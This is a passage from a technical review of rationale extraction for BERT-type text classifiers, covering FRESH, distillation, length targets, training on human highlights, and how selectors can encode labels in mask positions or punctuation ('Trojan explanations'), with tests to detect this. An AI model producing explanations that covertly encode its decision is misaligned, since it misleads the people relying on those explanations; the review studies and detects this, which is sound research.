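2. Use this classifier to score the importance of every token. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and BERT's attention weights.
3. Turn the scores into a mask, either by keeping the k highest-scoring tokens or by keeping the unbroken passage of k tokens with the highest total.
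4. Train a new classifier on the selected words only, and use it for the predictions.

The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the new classifier receives only the selected words. The pattern of selection could still reveal the label, because the first classifier has read the whole text.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with joint training on five datasets, using BERT-type networks throughout. The datasets were the Treebank (with two classes), the movie reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated, AG News (news stories by topic), Evidence Inference (the results of clinical trials) and MultiRC (questions about short passages). The table gives mean macro-F1 over five seeds for the better of the two ways of making a mask.

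| Dataset and share of text kept | Full text | Score function | HardKuma | FRESH with attention | FRESH with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Movie reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

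FRESH also varied less between runs. On the Treebank, the attention version stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. FRESH has no penalty weights to tune, but its results depend heavily on the choice of importance score. With gradient scores, it did worse than the score-function model on the Treebank and better on MultiRC. The comparison may also put joint training at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues updated only the top two layers of each network to save computation, and they suspect that replacing word vectors with zeros, as HardKuma does, hurts training in that setting.

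They also asked people to classify 100 movie reviews from the rationales alone, with three people per review. When each rationale was a single passage, people classified 92% of the reviews correctly with FRESH and 88% with the score-function model. They reached 84% with passages chosen at random, so almost any passage from most movie reviews is enough to tell the verdict. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time with FRESH, 57% with the score-function model and 65% with random passages, so FRESH was only slightly better than random selection.

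In FRESH, the selector cannot learn from the new predictor's mistakes. If the first classifier relied on a combination of words that the selector does not keep intact, no later step corrects the selection. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell why the method selected a particular rationale.

### One transformer in every role

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train a single transformer, like BERT, to both classify a text and mark its important words. The network classifies the full text and, in the same pass, outputs a separate mask for each class. The mask for the correct class is then used to make two altered copies of the text. One keeps the words the mask selects and fades the rest toward blank padding, and the other does the reverse. Both copies go through the same network, which is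 trained to produce masks for which the first copy is classified correctly and the second gives the correct class a low probability.

These extra passes change only the mask, so the network does not learn to classify the altered copies. Mask values vary continuously between 0 and 1, so the method needs no sampling. Each word's score also spreads to its neighbors over a distance the network predicts, which produces longer passages.

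Unlike a select-then-predict model, this classifier reads the whole text, so a word outside the rationale may well have affected the prediction. But producing the rationale does not lower accuracy. On the movie reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary BERT classifier and 0.930 for Brinner and Zarrieß's own BERT version of the Lei design. On 954 abstracts about invasive species, sorted by which of ten hypotheses they address, the scores were 0.777, 0.776 and 0.753, in the same order. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains over the ordinary classifier to chance variation between runs.

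The network outputs graded scores, so these results have no single selection rate. To measure overlap with human highlights, Brinner and Zarrieß took as many top-scoring tokens as people had marked. The overlap was 0.544 on the movie reviews and 0.416 on the abstracts, against 0.508 and 0.270 for the Lei design. Brinner and Zarrieß did not train the network on human highlights, but they chose which version of the model to keep by its agreement with highlights on held-out texts, which requires some annotated texts. Training also takes longer, because it needs a second pass through the network and more passes through the data.

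### Learning from a larger model

Joint training is hardest for small networks. Dai and Goebel attribute this to the "chicken and egg" problem between selector and predictor. Suppose the selector happens to pick words like "cardboard" early in training on appearance ratings. The predictor learns to predict the rating from those words. If the selector then picks "lovely amber colour", the predictor may do worse because it hasn't learned how those words relate to the rating, so training pushes the selector back toward "cardboard". Earlier researchers called this "interlocking".

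Dai and Goebel's remedy, REKD, trains a small "student" model to learn from a larger "teacher" that has already completed select-then-predict training. The student's loss combines four parts: its prediction error, a penalty for missing the target length, the difference between its word selections and the teacher's, and the difference between their predictions. Both models select words with Gumbel-softmax, and the comparison of their selections uses the same falling temperature. The student therefore matches the teacher's rough preferences at first and its nearly binary choices by the end.

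Dai and Goebel tested this on IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the tokens selected, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with about 15% of each image selected. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs. The students are smaller versions of BERT and of ViT, a transformer for images.

| Student | Data | Reading everything | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
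| BERT Small | IMDB | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | IMDB | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| ViT Small | CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| ViT Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

On IMDB, the students did better with a tenth of the text than the same networks did with all of it, but the full-text networks were trained without a teacher.

Further tests on CIFAR-10 indicate that the teacher's selections account for most of the gain. ViT Small reached 96.7% when it learned only from the teacher's selections, but 70.2% when it learned only from the teacher's predictions, worse than with no teacher. Dropping the student's own prediction error and length penalty, which makes the method resemble FRESH, lowered ViT Small's score by 0.1 points and ViT Tiny's by 0.8.

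REKD needs a good teacher model, because the student copies the teacher's bad selections as readily as its good ones. Dai and Goebel judge rationales by prediction accuracy at a fixed length and do not compare them with human highlights, so their results do not show whether the selected words would make sense to a reader.

### Which method fits

Scores from different papers can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments differ in their labels, data and selection rates. On the Treebank, Bastings and colleagues used five sentiment classes, while Jain and colleagues used two. The FRESH and single-transformer experiments used about 2,000 long movie reviews, while Dai and Goebel used IMDB, which has 50,000 reviews, and cut the reviews to 256 tokens. Selection rates range from 7% to 40%. Anyone choosing a method should compare the candidates on their own data, at the same selection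 rate and with several random seeds.

FRESH is a sensible first attempt for someone with a pretrained transformer and little time for tuning. It uses ordinary classifier training throughout and gives a baseline that joint training should have to beat. Trying both attention and gradient scores is worth the small extra effort.

SPECTRA suits cases where the selector should learn from the predictor and the rationale must stay within a length limit. It takes more programming, but its results vary little between runs. HardKuma can match its accuracy if the builder is willing to tune it and discard runs that select nothing. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax is easier to add to an existing network and has worked well with large pretrained models. For a small model that must run on limited hardware, it makes sense to train a large model this way first and then use REKD.

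The score-function method is now mainly useful when the builder can observe the predictor's loss but cannot backpropagate through it, for example when the predictor is a separate program. The single transformer is a good choice when accuracy on the full text matters most and highlighting the influential words is enough. It is the wrong choice when somebody needs assurance that the classifier never saw the words outside the rationale.

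## What the researcher can set and what the selector decides

With these training methods, a researcher can ask for rationales that are short, unbroken or predictive of a particular rating, but can't choose the words themselves. To specify that "lovely amber colour" should explain a beer's appearance rating, the researcher must have people mark words in the training texts and train the selector on their marks.

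### Many masks fit one label

The training data for the running review are its 12 tokens and the number 0.8, with no mask. Lei and colleagues made the mask a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses but that does not appear in the data. They did this because in most applications nobody has marked the correct words in the texts. Without a correct mask to compare against, training cannot detect when the selector picks the wrong words.

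Even for a short review, simple rules about length and shape leave many masks to choose from.

| Rule | Masks of the running review that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| None | 4,096 |
| At most three tokens | 299 |
| Exactly three tokens | 220 |
| One unbroken passage of one to three tokens | 33 |
| Exactly three adjacent tokens | 10 |

With the earlier penalty weights (λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 = 0.02), all 220 three-token masks have the same length penalty, 0.03. Nine of the ten unbroken ones also have the same switch penalty, 0.04, so "smells of wet" and "lovely amber colour" are penalised equally. The tenth, "wet cardboard .", has a switch penalty of only 0.02 because it runs to the end of the review. The penalties alone would therefore favour it as the three-token rationale for the beer's good appearance, even though it describes the smell.

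Only the prediction error distinguishes these masks, and it often does so poorly. The predictor learns from whatever words the selector passes on, so different selections can lead to the same prediction. Suppose the predictor learns to output 0.7 from "lovely" alone. The total loss is then 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the whole phrase, although a reader who sees only "lovely" cannot tell whether the reviewer means the colour or the taste. Longer texts give the selector even more choice because they repeat information. Drinkers who like a beer's look also tend to like its smell, so words about the smell can predict the appearance rating too.

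### Setting the length

Lei and colleagues kept the selector separate from the predictor partly to give researchers "knobs" for the kind of rationale they would accept. The original knobs, λ1 and λ2, set the penalty for each selected word and for each switch between selecting and skipping words. Raising λ1 shortens the rationales, but researchers learn by how much only after training. A good value for one task is also a poor guide to the next. For the AskUbuntu questions, where the prediction loss is different, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ1 from 0.008 to 0.015, at least twenty times those for the beer ratings.

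Most later work sets a target selection rate instead. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, replaced the price per word with a penalty on the distance from the target:

penalty = λ1 × |share of words selected − target rate| + λ2 × (number of switches)

Liu and colleagues used the same formula in 2025, and Dai and Goebel also trained toward a target length in 2026. Unlike a penalty on each selected word, a target penalizes rationales that are too short, so it discourages empty masks. But when one word would be enough, the selector has to add filler to meet a longer target. For the running review, a 25% target means three tokens, and all 220 three-token masks meet it exactly. A 10% target means 1.2 tokens, so the closest masks select a single token.

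A word budget sets only an upper limit. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues penalized only the words above the limit and limited the number of separate pieces in the same way. For reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, they held rationales to an average of eight words in four pieces. Because the limit is a penalty, individual rationales can exceed it. FRESH, which cuts the rationale to length, and SPECTRA, which builds the budget into the selection step, enforce the limit on every text. Neither approach ensures that the selected words are the right ones.

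### Selecting whole sentences

A researcher can also change the unit of selection, for example from words to whole sentences. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that makes a separate prediction from each candidate set of sentences and learns to give high scores to the candidates that led to the best predictions. Training requires only class labels. On three datasets the model was competitive with an ordinary BERT classifier, and on two it beat a pipeline that trains one model to find the evidence and another to classify from it.

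Whole sentences are easy to read, and a selector restricted to them cannot return a lone full stop or half a phrase, but the rationales are less precise. The running review is a single sentence, so its only nonempty rationale would be the entire review, including the part about cardboard. Splitting it at the commas gives three clauses and seven nonempty rationales, far fewer than 4,096 masks. The selector still chooses which clause to give as the reason, and if it is trained only on class labels, it can choose the wrong one.

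### The same length with different words

Liu and colleagues ran the basic select-then-predict design at three selection rates, and their results show that the length of a rationale does little to determine its content. The table compares the selected words with human-marked passages, using precision and F1, which also penalizes missed words. The last column is the highest F1 possible at each selection rate, calculated from the share of the text that people marked. All figures are percentages.

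| Aspect | Words selected | Prediction accuracy | Precision | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10.1 | 79.7 | 69.3 | 48.8 | 71 |
| Appearance | 19.8 | 86.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 97 |
| Appearance | 30.4 | 84.3 | 52.9 | 65.7 | 76 |
| Aroma | 10.0 | 82.9 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 78 |
| Aroma | 20.7 | 84.5 | 43.6 | 49.8 | 86 |
| Aroma | 30.7 | 81.8 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 67 |

Increasing the rate from 10% to 20% raised F1 by 23 points for appearance but lowered it by 14 points for aroma. People had marked about 70% of the words added for appearance, but only about 8% of those added for aroma, roughly the share that random picking would have given. A perfect selector would have raised F1 for aroma too. The right length for one aspect therefore can't be inferred from the right length for another.

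Prediction accuracy does not reveal this problem. Accuracy for aroma rose from 82.9% to 84.5% while the overlap with human marks dropped. For palate, accuracy was highest at the 30% rate (87.1%), where F1 was lowest (41.5%). Without marked texts, a researcher can only tune the rate by accuracy, and could easily choose one that produces worse rationales.

Each row comes from a separate training run, and Liu and colleagues used the same random seed for all their text experiments, so some of the differences may be chance. Guerreiro and Martins found that overlap with human marks can vary widely between seeds. The selector may therefore miss the words a researcher wants because of the seed as well as the rate.

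### Choosing the label

The label influences which words are selected more than any length setting does. If a researcher trains on aroma ratings instead of appearance ratings, the useful part of the example review changes from "lovely amber colour" to "smells of wet cardboard". Lei and colleagues rely on this when they train a separate selector for each aspect.

The form of the label matters too. Yu and colleagues trained their version of the basic design once on appearance ratings and once on two classes split at a rating of 0.6. With 10% of the words selected, precision was 90.1% with ratings and 86.1% with classes. They attribute the difference to the more detailed feedback that ratings give the selector. If 0.8 and 1.0 both become "positive", for example, training doesn't reward the selector for finding the words that distinguish a good-looking beer from a perfect one.

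A label still determines only what the selected words must predict, not which words to select. For appearance, "lovely", "lovely amber colour" and "amber colour , thin head" might all predict the label. Yu and colleagues also tried giving the selector a label predicted by a classifier that had read the whole text. This lets the selector choose words that support a specific label, but also makes it easier for it to signal that label through trivial words.

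### Choosing the class to support

Reviews often contain both positive and negative evidence, like "lovely amber colour" and "thin head" in the example review, and an ordinary rationale mixes them. Chang and colleagues designed a method that takes a class as input and selects the evidence for that class, even if that class is wrong.

With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, training uses three networks for each class. To learn which words support "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews. The third network, the discriminator, receives a rationale and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this estimate accurate and adjusts both selectors to raise it. In practice, the two selectors for each class share one network, which also receives the true label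 during training. After training, the true label is unknown, so the user chooses a class and the network always runs in the mode it used for texts of that class.

This setup favors words that are common in one class and rare in the other. Suppose "lovely" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and the classes are equally common. The selector that reads negative reviews can pick "lovely" in at most 5% of them. If the other selector picks it whenever it appears, a rationale of "lovely" comes from a positive review at least six times out of seven. A comma appears in almost every review of both classes, so both selectors can pick it equally often, and then it doesn't help the discriminator distinguish the classes. Chang and colleagues proved a version of this result under the assumption that words occur independently.

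On Amazon reviews that list pros and cons separately, the words selected for the opposite class had a precision of 72.2% for books and 76.4% for electronics. On beer reviews, F1 was higher than the basic design's at about the same selection rate for appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but much lower for aroma (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that the words people marked for aroma often include both praise and criticism, so a selector that picks only one misses some of them. They also found that the selector sometimes met its target rate by taking words with the right sentiment from other aspects.

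One published example has the same problem. For a beer with a positive appearance label, the evidence for "positive" is a phrase about two inches of frothy head. The evidence for "negative" is "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth. The user chose the class and the selector picked negative words, but they were about the wrong aspect of the beer. On hotel reviews rated for cleanliness, the opposite-class rationales led people to guess the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, often with words about other aspects of the hotel.

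The length of rationales for the opposite class is also harder to control. Chang and colleagues set a target of about 20% of the text for the Amazon reviews and chose their final settings by the length of the rationales for the correct class. The rationales for the opposite class came out at 15.2% for books and 10.2% for electronics.

### Training the selector on marked words

The only way to specify the words directly is to train the selector on examples in which a person has marked them. The selector already gives each token a probability p, so training can add a penalty of −log p for each marked token and −log(1 − p) for each unmarked token. Suppose an annotator marks "lovely amber colour" and "thin head", and the selector gives "lovely" a probability of 0.9, "amber" and "colour" 0.8 each, and every other token 0.1. The penalty is 5.9, of which "thin" and "head" contribute 4.6, so training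 mainly raises those two probabilities. The penalty changes smoothly with the probabilities, so backpropagation can update the selector without sampling.

DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design with and without this penalty on the ERASER datasets. The penalty raised agreement with human marks (token-level F1) from 0.38 to 0.69 on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement rose from zero to 0.23 on FEVER (checking claims against a text), 0.33 on CoS-E (commonsense questions) and 0.46 on MultiRC. It fell slightly on movie reviews, from 0.32 to 0.29, and was zero with or without the penalty on the two datasets with the longest documents. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on CoS-E and MultiRC to the instability of REINFORCE, so some of the gain came from preventing failed training runs. The penalty changed prediction scores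 by at most 0.014 on any dataset.

Marking every training text is expensive, so later researchers tested how many marks are enough. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of a basic model trained with marks on none, 25% or all of the training texts. The table gives token-level F1 in percent. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

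| Dataset | No marks | 25% marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 28.1 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| MultiRC | 23.9 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| BoolQ | 19.7 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 8.9 | 25.1 | 16.5 |
| FEVER | 25.4 | 40.7 | 68.9 |

Training with a quarter of the marks gave almost 90% of the gain from using all of them on MultiRC and about three quarters on BoolQ, but only about a third on FEVER and less than that on movie reviews. On Evidence Inference, the partly marked data gave better rationales than the fully marked data. The results are not fully comparable, because the fully supervised model's predictor reads the whole text and not only the rationale.

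Much smaller amounts of marked text can work when the texts are short. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained on Treebank sentences, only 0.5% of which had marks, and repeated the marked sentences so that every training batch contained some. They measured how well the selector's scores ranked the marked words above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.45. The selector got about 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 when every sentence had marks.

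Other kinds of data can replace some of the marks. *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (2024) describes a method that guides the selector using entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. The method's selections agreed with human marks about as well as they would under full supervision on every dataset except BoolQ, where annotators had marked many sentences, some of which looked unrelated to the question when read alone.

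DeYoung and colleagues also cite studies in which annotators who were already labeling texts needed little extra effort to mark their reasons, at least for some tasks. But annotators disagree about what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared single annotators with the majority and found an F1 of 0.87 on FEVER but only 0.62 on BoolQ, so a selector trained on one person's marks may do poorly against another's.

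### Whose reasons the marked words show

One objection to training on annotators' marks is that a selector that copies them shows people's reasons for the label rather than the model's reasons for its prediction.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments on the Treebank, a classifier reads the whole sentence and a separate selector scores the words. The training loss combines the classifier's prediction error, the selector's disagreement with human marks, and a term that trains the classifier to depend on the selected words. The researchers can switch the last two on or off. To test whether the classifier relies on the selected words, they measured how much its confidence drops when they delete those words (a larger drop is better) and when they keep only those words (a smaller drop is better).

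| Source of the words | Classifier trained to depend on them | Drop after deleting them | Drop after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | yes | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Human marks | yes | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Gradients | no | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Selector trained on human marks | no | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| Selector trained on human marks | yes | 0.319 | 0.167 |

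The objection holds for a selector trained only on human marks. Its words did about as well as gradient highlights on an ordinary classifier, and much worse than the same kind of selector combined with a classifier trained to depend on the selected words. The human marks themselves did worse than gradients, although the gap in the deletion test is within the variation between runs. Chan and colleagues point out that gradients come from the classifier itself, while the marks contain no information about it.

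The last row best answers the objection. The selector learned only from human marks, and the researchers then changed the classifier to fit the selector's words. The rationale started as the annotators' view, but the classifier then relied on it more. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.9% without the extra term to 93.8% with it. However, the extra term trains the classifier on the same two quantities that the test measures, so some improvement was to be expected. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also report that training the classifier and selector jointly with human highlights improved faithfulness, agreement with people and accuracy, including on texts that differed from the training data.

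In a select-then-predict model, the objection seems weaker, because the predictor receives only the selected words, however the selector learned to choose them. But a selector that has read the whole text may already have determined the answer. Human marks also cause a separate problem, because annotators mark the words that support the correct label, and the model sometimes predicts another one. If the predictor wrongly gives the example review a low appearance rating and the selector has learned to mark "lovely amber colour", the rationale correctly records the predictor's input but suggests a high rating to readers.

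Chan and colleagues observed this in a study in which five participants saw 50 Treebank sentences with a model's rationale highlighted and guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative. One of the models was a select-then-predict design trained with human marks. Its rationales agreed closely with the marks, but participants guessed its predictions correctly only 41% of the time, worse than chance. The model had often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that fit the right one. Yet participants were more confident in their guesses with this model's rationales than with any other model's. They guessed correctly 84% of the time for the selector in the last row of the table.

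Whether to train on annotators' marks therefore depends on what the rationale is for. A researcher who wants to learn which words in beer reviews go with a high rating should use the marks only to check the result, because a selector trained on them would mostly return what the annotators already believed. Training on the marks makes sense if the goal is a classifier that relies on the evidence experts consider relevant, as long as the classifier also learns to depend on the selected words and someone checks the rationales for its wrong predictions.

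## How the choice of words can encode the prediction

When a selector and predictor are trained on labels alone, the choice of words can reveal the label to the predictor, whatever the words mean. This is possible because the selector reads the whole text and the predictor receives the words it picked. Researchers call this encoding, and no limit on the length or shape of the selection prevents it.

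### A full stop that means "high rating"

Suppose the predictor has learned to output 0.8 when it receives a lone full stop. The selector can then pick just the final full stop of the running review. The squared error is 0, and with the penalty weights from the earlier example, the one word adds 0.01 and the one switch adds 0.02, for a total loss of 0.03. The loss for "lovely amber colour" is 0.08, so training favors the full stop.

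Smaller penalties don't remove the incentive. At the lowest weights that Lei and colleagues used on real reviews, selecting the full stop would give a loss of 0.0006, and selecting the phrase would give 0.0114. Almost all of that difference comes from the prediction error, because the phrase leaves some doubt about how good the beer looks, while a code can give the exact rating.

A code needs at least two signals. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* mentions a code in which the selector picks "." in positive texts and "," in negative ones. It also gives a toy case with two classes, 0 and 1, in which the text always determines the class. The selector picks only the first word of a text in class 0 and only the last word of a text in class 1, so the predictor can get every text right by checking which end the word came from. If high ratings are class 1, the rationale for the running review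 is ".". The rationale for a bad review that opened with "lovely label, murky beer" would be "lovely", because the review would be in class 0.

Yu and colleagues named this failure degeneration. The one-word rationales in the toy case are sufficient and compact but not comprehensive, because the real evidence stays in the complement. If a classifier can still predict the label from the complement, that is a sign of possible degeneration.

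In one example, a negative review of a beer's appearance compares the beer to swamp water. The basic select-then-predict design picked "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. A version whose selector also received a predicted label picked ". looks" and the same two "no"s, leaving out every word that describes the beer's color or clarity.

A code based on punctuation is easy to spot, but a code can take many other forms. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for any rationale that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. The label could depend on the number of capital letters in the selected words, or on the distance between two dashes. The predictor could also treat one class as the default and choose it whenever the selector leaves out the evidence for the others.

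### When a selection counts as encoding

Almost every review contains a full stop, whatever its rating. If half of all reviews have a high rating, then knowing that a review ends in "." leaves the probability of a high rating at 50%. Knowing that the selector picked that full stop can raise it to 100%. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this gap into a definition. A selection encodes if, for some rationales that really occur,

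P(label | the selected words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | the selected words)

A selector can encode the prediction even when it picks meaningful words. Suppose that, in line with the earlier figures for "lovely", 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones open with the word. A review that opens with "lovely" then has an 86% probability of being positive. A selector that picks the word whenever it opens a review does not encode the prediction, because the probability is still 86% once we know that the selector chose it. If another selector reads the rest of the review first and picks "lovely" only when the rest is also favorable, the probability given its choice could be close to 100%. Both selectors show the reader only "lovely", but the second one's choice also depends on text that the reader does not see.

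Puli and colleagues give a similar example with film reviews, some of which say that the writer's day was terrible and the film was "not great". A selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then select "terrible" because that word more often goes with a bad review. The prediction is right, but the selected word describes the writer's day, not the film.

A selection that does not encode the prediction can still be useless as an explanation. For example, a selector that always picks the first word of a text passes no hidden signal, but its rationales explain very little.

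Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard, under which the selection must not reveal anything about the unselected values either. In their example, the input is two independent numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector shows the predictor the following:

| First number | Second number | What the predictor sees | Label |
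|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first number = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second number = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second number = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each view occurs in only one row, so the predictor can always give the right sum and could work out the hidden numbers too. It sees only three of the eight values in the whole table. Without a code, it would need to see both numbers in every row.

Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector avoids such leaks if and only if the probability of a selection depends only on the selected values, and they found no existing method that met this condition. Nothing ensures that a selector that reads the whole text will meet it. If a selector picks "lovely" but would have picked "murky" if it were present, then choosing "lovely" reveals that "murky" is absent. By this standard almost every trained selector leaks something, so what matters in practice is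 how much of the prediction depends on the leak.

### Why one selected word is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training of a selector and a predictor can favor such codes over real evidence. They assume that the text fully determines its class, that every extra selected word raises the penalty, and that the text has at least as many words as there are classes. Under these assumptions, the best possible solution never selects more than one word. The argument has four steps:

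1. The selector can compute the class, because it reads the full text.
2. There are enough words to give each class its own position. The selector selects only the word at the position that stands for the computed class.
3. The predictor reads the class from the position and is always right.
4. A longer selection cannot predict better than that, and it has a higher penalty, so it cannot be the best solution.

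The position of a single selected token in the 12-token review can encode any of 12 classes. Restricting the shape of the rationale reduces the number of possible signals but does not eliminate them. For example, a selector that must pick exactly three adjacent tokens still has ten possible masks, more than enough for two classes. Deleting the unselected words instead of blanking them hides the positions of the selected words from the predictor, but the selector can still signal the class by choosing a comma or a full stop.

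When the text does not fully determine the label, the selector can encode a probability in the positions of the words it selects. The predictor learns which probability each mask stands for, so it does not need to use the words themselves. A 145-word review has 10,586 masks with at most two selected words, enough to specify a probability to four decimal places.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and there are ten classes, so the location of one pixel can encode the class. They used L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together and selects a fixed number of features, which they set to one pixel per image. Its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. No single pixel shows which digit somebody wrote, so the selector must have classified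 the image itself and encoded the class in the pixel's location.

The proof describes the best solution, which training does not always reach. INVASE, another joint method, selected nearly the same set of pixels for every digit, and Jethani and colleagues attributed this to poor optimization. A third joint model, which they built for comparison, selected a few pixels or none for the digits 1 and 7.

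### Words that only decide which other words matter

Joint training also tends to leave out words that determine which other words matter, though readers would want to see them. Suppose a stout's rating depends on what the review says about its head, and any other beer's rating depends on its color. The word "stout" then determines which part of the review counts. But the selector can use "stout" to choose the words about the head without selecting "stout" itself. The predictor receives words about the head and applies the rule for stouts, so selecting "stout" as well would only raise the penalty.

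Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control flow features and prove that the best joint solution excludes them. The proof compares a selector that picks the control flow features and the evidence they point to with one that picks only the evidence. Because each set of evidence belongs to a single rule, both selectors lead to equally good predictions, and the second has a lower penalty. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. When the X-ray is the better guide, a doctor reading the model's explanation would see it highlighted but not the test result that made it relevant.

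Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, in which the last feature always decided which of the others determined the label. Three joint methods selected this last feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, and in theory they should never have selected it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where they did to incomplete optimization and, for L2X, to a fixed selection size that sometimes left room for it.

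This problem still occurs, including in models that don't classify text. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a model that predicts a café's profit. Below 20°C the profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and at higher temperatures on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Models of this type usually replace each unselected value with 0. The model can therefore learn to leave out the temperature on every warm day, and its predictor learns that a 0 there means "warm". The explanations then list temperature as important only on cold days, although it matters every day. Ellinson and colleagues proved a minimum rate at which such a model misses important features, and the rate in their experiments was often close to it.

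### How a selection creates a correlation

These proofs describe the best solution but not how training reaches it. Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create a link between a word and the label even when the data contains no such link.

Suppose there are 1,000 high-rated and 1,000 low-rated reviews, all containing both commas and full stops. An untrained selector that picks one punctuation mark per review might happen to pick a full stop in 55% of the high-rated reviews and 45% of the low-rated ones, and a comma in the rest. Then 55% of the full-stop rationales come from high-rated reviews, so the predictor learns to predict a slightly higher rating when it sees a full stop. The selector can now improve the predictions by picking full stops more often in high-rated reviews and commas more often in low-rated ones, so its next updates widen the gap. Eventually the selected mark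 may predict the rating perfectly, even though every review contains both marks.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how earlier work treated the pairs of rationales and labels seen in training. These pairs are a sample from the data as filtered by one particular selector, but researchers had assumed they were a sample from the data itself. A word that is independent of the label in the original data can depend on it after this filtering.

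Researchers tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections, using beer reviews labeled for aroma. They trained a selector only on penalties for long or discontinuous selections, so it picked about 10% of each review without regard to the rating. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on the full texts. The full-text predictor's accuracy on the same fragments was about 58%. The researchers concluded that the fragments contained little information about the rating and that the predictor trained on them had learned accidental patterns.

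The 95% makes this experiment look like stronger evidence for encoding than it is. The predictor did much worse on validation reviews, so it had largely memorized the training fragments. The full-text predictor had never seen fragments during training, so its 58% may understate how much information they contain. The result does show that a predictor can fit almost any selection on the training data. The selector then gets little feedback that its choices are bad, and an accidental pattern can develop into a code as training continues.

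### Predicting the decision from the mask alone

If a model's mask is enough to predict the model's decision, the selection may be carrying a code. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this as follows:

1. Train a select-then-predict model and record its mask and its decision for each text.
2. Train a separate classifier to predict the decision from the mask alone, a string of 0s and 1s without any words.
3. Compare the classifier's accuracy with random guessing.

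The test covered Lei and colleagues' basic design, HardKuma and FRESH. The datasets were the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, AG News, IMDB, Evidence Inference, 20 Newsgroups (forum posts on 20 topics) and Elec (electronics reviews). The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks cases where training did not converge.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Basic design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
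| Treebank | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The masks of the basic design and HardKuma usually predicted the decision better than those of FRESH, but FRESH's masks also did better than guessing on every dataset.

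A second test checks whether punctuation encodes the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg counted the commas, full stops, dashes, brackets, a few other symbols and capital letters in each rationale, and measured its length. They then trained a classifier to predict the model's decision from these features. For comparison, they did the same with features from the full text.

| Dataset | Full text | Basic design | HardKuma | FRESH |
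|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |

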